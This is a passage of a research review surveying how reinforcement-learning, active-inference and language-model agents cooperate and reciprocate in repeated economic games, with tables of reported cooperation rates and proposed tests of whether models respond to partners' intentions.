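In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents with no built-in reciprocity that learned to cooperate with each other. The agents played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, half the time against another learner and half the time against a randomly chosen fixed strategy, and had to work out from the moves what kind of partner they had. When the researchers told the agents who their partner was, or removed the fixed strategies, the agents ended up defecting against each other.

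Weis and colleagues explain cooperation by mutual extortion rather than goodwill. An agent that adapts to its partner during a game is open to extortion, since the partner can make cooperation the agent's best reply while keeping a larger share for itself. When two agents try to extort each other, they push each other towards cooperation. Each agent infers its partner's disposition, in the sense of a strategy, but need not represent why the partner follows that strategy.

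Some recent work tries to infer agents' aims. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards that would explain an agent's behaviour. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to repeated public goods games and allows a player's intention to change during the game. In *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026), an agent receives unreliable cues about others' goals and must decide whether to work with them or alone.

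### Understanding a partner and caring about it

*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) separates what an agent knows about its partner from how much it cares about that partner. Its agents use active inference, as Mahadew and Shock's did for execution errors. Each agent estimates how inclined its partner is to cooperate, how strongly the partner reciprocates, how consistent the partner is and how much the partner cares about others. These agents come closest to representing another agent's motives among those in this section with reported results.

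A separate number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the agent's own concern for its partner. Leaving aside the value of information, it chooses the move with the highest

(1 − λ) × own expected payoff + λ × partner's expected payoff.

In the helping game, an agent that considers only the current round helps if 3λ > 1 − λ, that is, if λ > 1/4, whatever it expects its partner to do. With Axelrod's payoffs, which Albarracin and colleagues used, the threshold is 0.2 if the partner is sure to defect and 0.4 if the partner is sure to cooperate. An agent with λ = 0.3 would therefore cooperate with a defector and defect against a cooperator, which is the reverse of reciprocity.

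When both agents had the same λ, mutual cooperation rose from 20% of rounds at λ = 0.3 to 53% at 0.4, 83% at 0.5 and 99% at 0.7. Learning about the partner made much less difference, raising mutual cooperation by at most 6 percentage points when the partner's λ was 0.7.

Two agents that modelled each other but had a λ of 0 never achieved mutual cooperation, while two with a λ of 0.6 did so in 95% of rounds. Albarracin and colleagues conclude that prediction cannot replace concern. But the agents in this comparison planned only one round ahead, so those with a λ of 0 had no reason to cooperate. In a separate test against tit-for-tat, an agent with a λ of 0.3 cooperated 47% of the time when it planned one round ahead and 95% when it planned two. Predicting the partner's response can therefore greatly increase cooperation when an agent plans more than one round ahead.

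Concern also left agents open to exploitation. Against a partner that always defected, an agent with a λ of 0.6 earned 0 per round while its partner earned 5. The agent predicted the defections almost perfectly but kept cooperating, because nothing it learned about its partner could change λ. Albarracin and colleagues propose making λ depend on how much the partner seems to care, much as the Bayesian Reciprocator adjusts its concern, but they have not yet built such an agent.

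## How language-model agents reciprocate in repeated games

A large language model can start playing a game from its written rules, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent usually needs a great deal of practice before it can play well. The language model retains nothing between requests, so its only information about its partner is what researchers include in the text they send. By editing that text, they can lengthen the agent's memory, shorten it or replace it with a false one.

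### A typical experiment

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) uses a typical prisoner's dilemma design. Four models (DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5) play ten rounds with Axelrod's payoffs, with 30 runs per condition. The partner is either a second agent with the same configuration or one of four fixed strategies: tit-for-tat, always cooperating, always defecting and choosing at random.

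Before each round, researchers send the model a prompt that describes the payoffs and lists some or all of the earlier moves. The two moves often have neutral labels, such as L and R. The prompt may also include the chance of another round. Some researchers ask only for the move, while others ask the model to write out its reasoning first and record both the reasoning and the move.

A model's measured cooperation rate depends on how it is prompted and how its answers are read. In *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 121 one-round games with different payoffs. Its choices looked almost random when it had to reply with only a label, but closely resembled those of more than 500 people when it had to reason through a set of steps and a second model filtered out illogical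 answers. With the same reasoning and filtering, Qwen2.5 7B stayed close to the Nash equilibrium.

### The strategies of five models

A recorded game shows only how an agent responds to the situations that arise in it. If both players always cooperate, the record doesn't show how either would have responded to a defection. Pal and colleagues avoided this problem by describing every possible previous round to five models and asking for the next move 50 times per situation.

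All five models always cooperated after mutual cooperation, but they differed after a round in which only one player had cooperated. The last column of the table, derived from their answers, gives the average number of rounds that two copies of a model would need to return to mutual cooperation if one defected by mistake and no further errors occurred.

| Model | Cooperates after only it cooperated | Cooperates after only its partner cooperated | Closest known strategy | Rounds to recover |
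|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% | Forgiver | Never recovers |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 2% | Win-stay-lose-shift | About 10 |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | Permanent retaliation | Never recovers |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 54% | Between win-stay-lose-shift and Forgiver | About 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26% | 98% | Generous tit-for-tat | About 4 |

Once cooperation breaks down between two copies of GPT-4o, neither ever cooperates again. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same behavior in GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, which switches permanently to defection after a single bad experience.

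Claude Sonnet 4's failure is more surprising because it always cooperates after mutual defection. After a mistake, however, two copies never reach mutual defection, because they alternate defecting as two tit-for-tat players would. Forgiver repairs mistakes when players take turns, but Pal and colleagues described a game in which players move simultaneously.

Claude Sonnet 4's strategy is also slightly too forgiving for the payoffs in this experiment. As with win-stay-lose-shift under the same payoffs, a partner who always defects against it earns as much on average as it would from mutual cooperation. The defector gets the higher payoff first, so any chance of the game ending makes defecting the better choice. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same answers whether the chance of ending after each round was 1% or 50%. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro became less cooperative as the end became more likely, as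 theory suggests.

The forgiving strategy still did well against the other models. Pal and colleagues calculated the results of a tournament between the five estimated strategies for each of 15 versions of the experiment, and Claude Sonnet 4's strategy won 12 of them.

A single added instruction could change these strategies completely. When Pal and colleagues added "Maximize your own number of points", Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro defected almost regardless of what had happened in earlier rounds. Adding "Be a saint" made every model except Llama 3.3 70B cooperate almost unconditionally. The table therefore shows how the models behave without such instructions, which may not reflect a lasting disposition.

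The amount of history mattered too. When Pal and colleagues described the last two rounds instead of one, Claude Sonnet 4 began to defect even after a round of mutual cooperation if its partner had exploited it in the round before.

### When longer histories reduce cooperation

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of memory on a much larger scale. They had copies of the same model play each other for up to 500 rounds and varied how many previous rounds the agents could see, from none to 80. They instructed the agents to aim for the highest long-term reward and told them the probability of another round, for example 99%. The agents wrote out their reasoning before each move.

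Seven models played four games, with three runs for each setting. Two of the games were the prisoner's dilemma and a trust game. The third was a public goods game, in which contributors get back less than they put in but the group benefits. The fourth was the traveller's dilemma, in which each player names a price and the one who names the lower price gains at the other's expense. The table shows how often the agents cooperated when they could see 2 rounds and when they could see 80.

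| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 100% → 100% | 74% → 53% | 70% → 35% | 51% → 10% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.1% → 20.6% | 44% → 5% | 42% → 3% | 29% → 3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% → 100% | 75% → 4% | 93% → 13% | 93% → 7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 51% → 7% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 100% → 100% | 83% → 46% | 99% → 100% | 45% → 2% |
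| Mistral-7B | 97% → 85% | 75% → 50% | 25% → 17% | 38% → 35% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100% → 100% | 99% → 98% | 89% → 8% | 98% → 98% |

Longer histories lowered cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. Some of these declines were small, such as Mistral-7B's in the trust game, but many were nearly total. The effect depended as much on the game as on the model. GPT-OSS-120B always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma but almost stopped cooperating in the other three games.

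The models still cooperated more with a little memory than with none. Gemma-3-12B cooperated in 3% of rounds of the prisoner's dilemma without any history, but in every round once it could see the previous one. GPT-OSS-20B also cooperated most, 99% of the time, with a single round of history. Its cooperation fell to 36% with five rounds of history and 12% with forty. It was 20.6% with eighty, but that figure is uncertain because the three runs differed widely.

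Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to conflicts accumulating in the record. A model chooses its words partly at random, so an agent that normally cooperates will occasionally defect. Its partner retaliates, and both moves remain visible for up to 80 rounds. Each retaliation adds to the record and makes the next more likely. Mahadew and Shock's learning agents had a similar problem, because every conflict lowered their expectations for the next round.

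This would also explain why the runs differ so much when histories are long, since an early defection in one run can start a conflict that never begins in another. In the public goods game, the standard deviation of Llama-4-Scout's cooperation across runs was 0.2 percentage points with a two-round history and 24 points with an 80-round history.

Liu and colleagues also paired agents that could see 2 rounds of history with agents that could see 80. In the trust game, the Llama-4-Scout agent with the longer history cooperated 28 percentage points less often than its partner. In the public goods game, a GPT-OSS-20B agent with a short history cooperated 33 points more often than the two agents with long histories in its group. A short history works like forgiveness because the agent soon can no longer see a past defection.

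### Replacing the history

A long prompt might also confuse a model regardless of the prompt's content. To test this, Liu and colleagues kept the visible history in the trust game at 80 rounds but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation rose substantially in all five models they tested. The improvement was smaller when they left more real rounds in the record.

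The collapse therefore depends on the content of the history, not only its length. Liu and colleagues regard the sensitivity to past defections as a weakness, but an agent that infers its partner's disposition from past behaviour should also become more cooperative after seeing 78 rounds of cooperation. The experiment does not distinguish such inference from a tendency to continue patterns in the text.

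A sensible agent would also give less weight to old evidence if its partner could change. Most of the defections in these long histories came from conflicts that both players contributed to, so they were weak evidence that the partner was hostile by nature. To recognize this, an agent would have to consider its own earlier defections, as the Bayesian Reciprocator does.

### What written reasoning can show

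Liu and colleagues searched about 378,000 written explanations for words associated with forward-looking reasoning and compared them with words associated with following the history or avoiding risk. With 80 rounds of history, the forward-looking share averaged 0.50 in the combinations of model and game where cooperation lasted and 0.34 in the others.

Liu and colleagues also found that words such as "betray" and "risk" were about as frequent with long histories as with short ones, but words such as "trust" and "sustain" became rarer, falling by 57% in GPT-OSS-20B. They conclude that the agents lose their cooperative intent rather than becoming more suspicious.

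Word counts alone can't establish this. Agents that have been defecting for 50 rounds will probably write less about sustaining cooperation because they have none to sustain, whatever caused the first defection. Their words may describe the collapse without explaining it. Agents can also mention a defection without responding to it. In some settings, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B referred to defection in up to about 90% of their explanations and still cooperated at high rates.

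To test whether reasoning style affects behaviour, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) Mistral-7B on selected explanations from the public goods game that contained a lot of forward-looking reasoning. The table shows cooperation with 80 rounds of history, including in three games that the training examples did not cover.

| Game | Mistral-7B | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | 50.3% | 99.9% |
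| Prisoner's dilemma | 85.3% | 100.0% |
| Traveller's dilemma | 16.6% | 95.9% |
| Trust game | 34.8% | 100.0% |

The model may have learned to cooperate rather than to think ahead. Liu and colleagues selected the examples by their reasoning, ignoring the moves, but 98% of those selected ended in cooperation. The model had not simply memorised the name of the cooperative move, because that name differed between the prisoner's dilemma and the traveller's dilemma.

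The fine-tuned agents played copies of themselves, so an agent that cooperated unconditionally would have scored just as well in most of these games. Games against a partner that always defects would help to distinguish reciprocity from unconditional cooperation. Results from the traveller's dilemma hint that the cooperation was not wholly unconditional, since at some history lengths between 12% and 25% of runs still ended in a race to name the lowest price.

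Liu and colleagues also ran the games without asking the models for written reasoning, which often prevented the collapse in cooperation. In the trust game with 80 rounds of history, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time without written reasoning and 6.9% with it. The researchers suggest that writing about past defections makes retaliation easier to justify.

This effect was not universal. Gemma-3-12B always cooperated in the traveller's dilemma when it gave no reasons, but did so 35% of the time when it gave them. In the public goods game, giving reasons increased cooperation instead, and agents that gave none earned only what they would get if nobody contributed. When GPT-OSS-20B could see 80 rounds, it earned about the same in the prisoner's dilemma with or without reasoning.

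A model that cooperates without reasoning may not be reciprocating. In the prisoner's dilemma, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round when it gave no reasons, even when it couldn't see the history of play. In that case it had no moves to respond to, so it must have cooperated by default. When it gave reasons but saw no history, it cooperated 36% of the time.

### Repetition, contracts and mediators

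In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared repeated play, where agents can respond to a partner's past moves, with other arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players. They used the same four kinds of game and tested six agents: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each agent to maximise its own points.

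In a single round with no further arrangement, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time except in the public goods game, where it did so about 20% of the time. The more capable models thus cooperated less when cooperation did not pay. Tewolde and colleagues then tried four changes:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with probability 0.8 and see the last three rounds.
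- **Reputation:** players change partners every round but see how each new partner has behaved.
- **Mediation:** players can let a mediator choose for them, and the mediator's choice depends on who else has done so.
- **Contracts:** players agree in advance on payments that depend on their moves.

The helping game shows how contracts and mediators work. Suppose a contract requires anyone who refuses to help to pay the other player 2. If B helps, A gets 2 by helping and 3 − 2 = 1 by refusing. If B refuses, A gets −1 + 2 = 1 by helping and 0 by refusing. A therefore does better by helping, whatever B does. A mediator could instead help on behalf of both players if both delegate to it, and refuse on behalf of the delegating player if only one does. Delegating is then never worse for A than refusing, and it gives A 2 instead of 0 if B also delegates.

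The agents had to design the contracts and mediators themselves, then vote on which proposal to use. The table shows the average gain on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which the models that earned more became more common.

| Arrangement | Six agents equally common | After selection |
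|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation (partner's own past moves) | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation (also the moves of the partner's past partners) | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all sustain cooperation in equilibrium, as long as further rounds are likely enough in the arrangements that depend on them. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium. Under repetition, each agent has to work out whether its partner will reciprocate, whereas a good contract makes cooperation the best move whatever the partner intends. This may be why contracts worked better in the mixed group.

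Capability mattered most when the agents had to understand a new arrangement. Under mediation, GPT-4o scored 0.24, while both versions of Gemini 3 Flash scored more than 0.85. Under repetition, the scores ranged only from 0.50 for GPT-4o to 0.65 for Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning, and uncertainty could account for much of that difference. GPT-4o sometimes recognised the best move but chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

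Under repetition, selection raised the score because agents that defected unpredictably earned less and became rarer. Without any arrangement, selection removed the more cooperative agents. The simulation included only these six agents, so it does not show whether a new model designed to exploit the others could take over.

Repetition also worked less well in some games. In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round. In the prisoner's dilemma, changing the visible history between two and four rounds made little difference. This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' results, since their largest declines came with longer histories or in other games.

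When partners changed, the agents cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner who had just defected. A separate model classified the agents' reasoning and detected reciprocity in some explanations under repetition, mainly from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not under reputation. Giving the agents more information about the partner's past partners reduced cooperation further, although it could have helped them tell a justified defection from an unprovoked one.

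Smaller models can cooperate much more than people do when partners keep changing. Gao and Raffo (2026) tested five open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*. People who kept changing partners cooperated 28.5% of the time, while several of the models cooperated more than 80% of the time, even though the researchers had told them that their partners would change.

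### Moving second and repaying trust

In CoopEval, both players choose at the same time even in the trust game, so the second player must decide whether to repay trust before knowing whether the first has shown any. Other experiments keep the moves sequential.

In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) tested the public chatbots ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard between November 2023 and January 2024. Each player started with 12 points. The first mover could send 0, 4, 8 or 12 points, which the experimenters tripled, and the second mover could return any share of their total. In a single round, all three models sent about half their points, as people did, but they returned more. People returned 17% of their total, compared with 23% for Claude, 27% for Bard and 32% for ChatGPT-4. A first mover who sends all 12 points breaks even if the second mover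 returns 25% of their total.

When the same players met for six rounds, people doubled the share they returned in the first round to 34%. ChatGPT-4 went up to 51%, but Claude and Bard returned only about 20%. When a second mover returned 10 percentage points more, human first movers sent about 14 points more in the next round. None of the three models sent significantly more, and Claude sent less.

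These differences may partly reflect the method. Each model played both roles in five repeated games within a single request, so it never responded to an independent partner. The human data came from 82 women in an experiment on testosterone. All three models are long out of date, so the results mainly show that a model can make a human-like first offer without responding to its partner as people do.

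*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o with 112 people in a sequential prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4o returned help 98% of the time, while people did so 31% of the time. After a refusal, GPT-4o helped 2% of the time.

The number of points a second mover gave up by returning help affected GPT-4o agents much less than people. When returning help meant accepting 45 points instead of 90, the largest sacrifice tested, 15% of people and 90% of GPT-4o agents did so. When it meant accepting 75 points instead of 80, 50% of people and 98% of GPT-4o agents did. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, two small models trained for reasoning, almost never cooperated.

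GPT-4o's replies look like strong reciprocity, but a dislike of being ahead could also produce them. Lu and colleagues fitted a preference model to the choices and estimated this dislike (β in the inequality-aversion model) at 0.61 for GPT-4o and 0.24 for people. In the helping game, a β above 1/4 is enough to make B return help and refuse after a refusal. The fitted model has no separate term for reciprocity, so the estimate can't distinguish the two explanations.

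### Training a model to have set preferences

Lu and colleagues then tried to give GPT-4o specific preferences by fine-tuning two versions, each on 400 worked examples of the sequential prisoner's dilemma. They trained one to maximise its own expected payoff and the other to follow a partly Kantian rule, which gives equal weight to the model's own expected payoff and to what it would get if the other player used the same strategy.

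A Kantian agent can behave like a reciprocator without judging its partner. Suppose the agent is equally likely to move first or second in the helping game. If everyone returned help, the agent would gain 3 when it moved first and lose 1 when it moved second, so returning help is a good general rule. If everyone also helped first, nobody would have to respond to a refusal, so the rule gives the agent no reason to help after one. The agent therefore returns help and answers a refusal with a refusal, whatever its partner intended.

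The table shows the average results for six sets of payoffs in each game.

| | People | GPT-4o | Selfish version | Kantian version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps when moving first | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Returns help | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Helps after a refusal | 6% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Trusts in the trust game | 44% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Repays trust | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |

In the game used for training, the selfish version learned never to return help. In the trust game, it still repaid trust 55% of the time, although a selfish agent should never do so. It also always helped when it moved first, even when its stated beliefs implied that refusing would earn more. For example, with payoffs of 90, 45, 15 and 10, it said it expected half of second movers to return help and 47% to help after a refusal, which would give it about 28 points for helping and about 50 for refusing.

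Lu and colleagues think this error may have come from the training examples, which included many games in which helping first was the best move. Fine-tuning changed the model's behaviour without giving it consistent preferences. Describing the selfish or Kantian preferences in the prompt, without any training, worked even less well, and cooperation stayed high with both descriptions.

### Newer models

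Newer models seem to rely more on a partner's record and less on other cues. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play a 20-round prisoner's dilemma against programmed partners. They varied whether the partner played generously or tried to extort a larger share, its initial reputation, and its facial expressions after each round.

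Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o responded to their partner's strategy, initial reputation and expressions, though to different degrees. Claude 3.5 responded mostly to strategy, while GPT-4o gave initial reputation nearly as much weight. In Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, strategy and reputation mattered most, and expressions mattered only under some conditions. Some of these newer models kept cooperating in the last round, while others systematically defected when their partner could no longer retaliate.

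A model that cooperates until the last round and then defects was probably helping for what it would gain in later rounds. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, look for such motives more directly in several of the most advanced models available. In their simulated environment, a model chooses between packages of work that earn credits for itself and for another model. Each model pays 10 credits per round for its upkeep, and the environment shuts down any model whose balance falls below zero.

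In one version, the researchers tell the model that its counterpart will never learn about the choice, which removes the prospect of a return favour. Stanca and colleagues removed it for human players by keeping the second mover's turn secret. If the model then helps less, some of its earlier help was probably strategic. If it helps just as much, reciprocity is a less likely explanation, although the model may still expect a counterpart with similar goals to use the credits well.

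Perrault and Wilder found that models cooperated for substantively different reasons, and that changing the description of the task, or of a model's role in it, could dramatically alter that model's behaviour. A motive estimated under one prompt is therefore a weak guide to what the same model will do under another.

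## Whether language-model agents respond to intentions or only to moves

Researchers can vary a partner's intention while keeping the outcome the same by changing a sentence of a language model's prompt, for example from "A chose not to help" to "A chose to help, but an error reversed the move". Experimenters needed dice, coin flips and forced moves to do this with human players.

Although a few studies come close, no published experiment appears to have compared how a model responds in all four cases: when it learns that its partner chose a move, made it by mistake, had no alternative, or left it to chance.

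### Mistakes and apologies

Akata, Schulz and colleagues, in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had GPT-4 play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. After its partner defected, GPT-4 usually defected for the rest of the game, but it was more forgiving when told that its partner could make mistakes. This information changed neither the payoffs nor the partner's moves, so GPT-4 was responding to more than those. But the prompt did not identify any particular move as a mistake, and because the game was repeated, a selfish player would also have had a reason to give its partner another chance.

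In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) held the outcome of a prisoner's dilemma round fixed and studied the messages that followed. They told two copies of a model how the previous round had ended. Each copy decided whether to apologise, saw the other's decision and message, and then chose its next move. The table shows how often the agents cooperated after an apology that did not reduce the apologiser's payoff.

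| Model | Only the apologiser had defected: apologiser, partner | Both had defected: apologiser, partner |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73%, 76% | 79%, 87% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96%, 66% | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99%, 46% | 99%, 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48%, 21% | 49%, 50% |

After a Claude agent exploited its partner, the partner cooperated 76% of the time if the agent apologised and 46% of the time if it did not. An apology can suggest that the agent regrets the move, so it should affect a partner that responds to intentions. But the agents chose whether to apologise, and whatever led to an apology may also have led to cooperation. Most of the prompts also described an earlier round. Claude apologised for exploiting its partner about 70% of the time if both agents had apologised in that round, and 23% of the time if only Claude had. A history of mutual apology could encourage both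 a new apology and a cooperative reply. Assigning apologies at random would remove this problem.

Gemini's results suggest that outcomes matter a great deal. After an apology, the partner cooperated less than half the time if the apologiser had exploited it, but always or nearly always if both had defected. The apologies were equally reliable in both situations, since apologisers almost always cooperated afterwards. In a further experiment, apologisers could take over some of their partner's penalty, but doing so changes the outcome as well as the message.

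Messages also helped agents resume cooperation when moves could go wrong. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), Gemma-3-12B agents did so after mutual defection 22% of the time with messages and 9% without them.

Other prompts vary something close to intention. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) includes histories in which the partner has just defected, has apologised for a defection, or has cooperated twice since defecting to show that it wants to rebuild trust. The third history also changes the partner's moves. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) describes the opponent in an ultimatum game as either a human or an AI. This varies who made the offer, but not whether anyone chose it.

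### A direct test

The helping game could provide the missing comparison. A moves first, and the language model plays B. The prompt states that the two will never meet again, so B has nothing to gain from a good reputation with A. B learns what A did and reads one of four explanations for it. The table shows what to expect if B responds to intentions.

| Explanation of A's move | If A helped, B returns help | If A did not help, B punishes |
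|---|---|---|
| A chose it | Most often | Most often |
| A had no other option | Less often | Less often |
| A coin flip decided it | Less often | Less often |
| A chose the opposite, but an error reversed it | Least often | Least often |

If B responds only to outcomes, its replies will be the same in all four rows. B needs a way to punish A, such as paying 1 to take 3 from A. Without it, most models would probably withhold help after any refusal, so a model that excuses accidents would look the same as one that doesn't.

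The test would also need many wordings and payoff sizes, since irrelevant details can have large effects. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma by the same factor, which they varied from 0.01 to 1,000. This leaves the incentives unchanged, but Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91%. The rate for Claude Haiku 4.5, the steadiest of the five models, varied by 8 percentage points. A small difference in cooperation between "A chose it" and "a coin flip decided it" in a single prompt would therefore be weak evidence that a model responds to intentions.

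### Inferring a hidden role

To respond to an intention, a model has to infer it and then act on the inference. In *Inferring Latent Intentions*, Quan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that tests the inference with a word game. Five of six agents, the citizens, secretly receive the same word, such as "banana", and the sixth, the spy, receives a different one, such as "apple". At first nobody, including the spy, knows who the spy is. Each agent describes its word in one sentence without lying, and then they all vote to eliminate a suspect. The citizens win by eliminating the spy. To win, the spy usually has to survive until only two players remain.

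Quan and colleagues compared three kinds of agent, using GPT-4o and three other models of its generation. The simplest decided directly from the descriptions. The second had to judge each player's role before deciding. The third also used a theorem prover, a program that checks logical arguments, to test whether other players' descriptions fitted its own word.

Agents with the theorem prover won 17.1% of their games as spies. Quan and colleagues report that this win rate was 24% higher than that of agents that only judged roles and 78% higher than that of the simplest agents, which implies rates of about 14% and 10%. If everyone voted at random, the spy would reach the final two about a third of the time, so the citizens were evidently picking up real clues.

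Asking these models to consider other players' roles before acting therefore seems to help. But a spy can also win by hiding well, so the win rate does not measure inference alone. In this benchmark, "intention" means a hidden role, which is determined by the word a player received. An agent can work out this role by comparing descriptions, without considering why any player acted as they did. In the helping game, A's refusal could be a slip, a punishment or an attempt to avoid the cost of 1, and the benchmark does not test whether a model can tell these apart.

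### Expecting trust to be repaid

How an agent should interpret a move also depends on what it expected beforehand. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, estimated what 20 models expect of second movers in a trust game where the amount sent triples. They used a chain of predictions:

1. The model sees how much five second movers received and how much they returned.
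2. It predicts what fraction the next second mover will return.
3. A program generates five new results in which each dollar goes back with that probability.
4. The model sees only the new results and makes another prediction, and so on for 30 rounds.

Because the model's input never includes more than five results, its output soon depends on its own prior rather than the original data. Yan and colleagues started the chains with return rates from 10% to 90%, and the chains typically converged within 20 rounds.

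In experiments with people, second movers return an average of 37.2% of what they receive, slightly more than the third that a first mover needs to break even. GPT-4.1's predictions were closest to the human data, while GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast predicted lower returns. The predictions of Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B had two separate peaks, as if for two kinds of people. An earlier paper, *Decoding GPT's hidden "rationality" of cooperation* (Bauer, Liebich and colleagues, 2023), found that GPT overestimated how often people cooperate.

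The chains measure a model's average expectation better than its uncertainty. If a model reported its average estimate every time, instead of giving answers that varied with its uncertainty, the chain would settle around the right average but with too little spread. A model whose expectations had a standard deviation of 11.4 percentage points, the same as the human data, would then appear to have one of about 8.

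Yan and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4.1's expectations of others matched its own behaviour as a second mover. They predicted how much it would return after seeing one earlier result. Predictions that started from GPT-4.1's own expectations were only slightly more accurate than those that started from the human data, with typical errors of 11.9 and 12.7 percentage points. The typical error was 16.1 points when the predictions treated every return rate as equally likely.

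The prompt for the chains asked the model to imagine being a researcher, so the model was predicting strangers' behaviour rather than deciding whether to trust someone. A correct prediction also doesn't show whether second movers return money out of gratitude, guilt or habit.

### From beliefs to moves

A model may estimate its partner's behavior well and then fail to use the estimate. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studied this in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models repeatedly played simple games against opponents who chose between moves, such as cooperating and defecting, with fixed probabilities. Simple statistical models trained on the language models' internal activity estimated these probabilities more accurately than the language models did when asked directly.

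But the models made poor use of this information. In about 95% of games, the model would have earned more by choosing the best response to the decoded estimate. The estimates did affect the models' moves, but only weakly. When Sobotka and colleagues altered the internal activity to represent a different opponent, the model's choices moved closer to those it would make against that opponent in around 70% of trials, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

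Estimating a fixed probability takes little more than counting moves, but another task came closer to inferring what an opponent wants. The prompt described two possible opponents with different payoffs, and the model had to work out from the moves which one it was facing. When the prompt listed the opponents' strategies instead of their payoffs, the larger models' internal activity indicated the right opponent more than 75% of the time. When the models had to work out the strategies from the payoffs, accuracy sometimes fell almost to chance.

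Yet the larger models chose the best move more often in the payoff task than in the easier one. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves, without representing which opponent they faced. Good play is therefore weak evidence that a model has understood its opponent. However, these models had to answer with a single letter, and might have done better if allowed to reason in writing.

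### What a strategy label leaves out

In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) try to identify a model's own "behavioural intention", which they define as a rule that turns the history of a game into the next move. They generated games played by four known strategies (always cooperating, always defecting, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift) and trained a program to recognise them. At a 5% error rate, the best version was right about 94% of the time. They then applied the program to ten-round games between language models and kept the cases where it was more than 90% confident.

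Win-stay-lose-shift accounted for 46.5% of the strategy labels for Llama 3.1 405B, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's most common label was always cooperating, at 31.7%. Mistral Large had the most even mixture, with tit-for-tat most common at 29.9%. These percentages partly reflect how Huynh and colleagues handled ambiguous games, since they counted every label that fitted. For example, a game in which both players cooperate for ten rounds fits always cooperating, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift, so it counted towards all three.

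Han and colleagues used a similar method in their study of payoff sizes but recorded whether each game matched a rule exactly. Of the games labelled tit-for-tat, 94.6% matched none of the four rules, as did 97.1% of those labelled win-stay-lose-shift. They therefore treat the labels as resemblances, not as strategies the models were following.

Even an exact match would not establish the agent's motive. Suppose B moves second in the helping game and has copied A's move in every round so far, with no errors. The table gives four possible reasons and shows how B's behaviour in two new situations would depend on the reason.

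| Why B copies A | A meant to help but slipped, and B knows it | A helps in a last round that B knows is the last |
|---|---|---|
| B dislikes unequal payoffs | B does not help | B helps |
| B responds to what A meant | B helps | B helps |
| B wants A to keep helping | B helps, if that prevents retaliation | B does not help |
| B continues the pattern of earlier rounds | B does not help | B helps |

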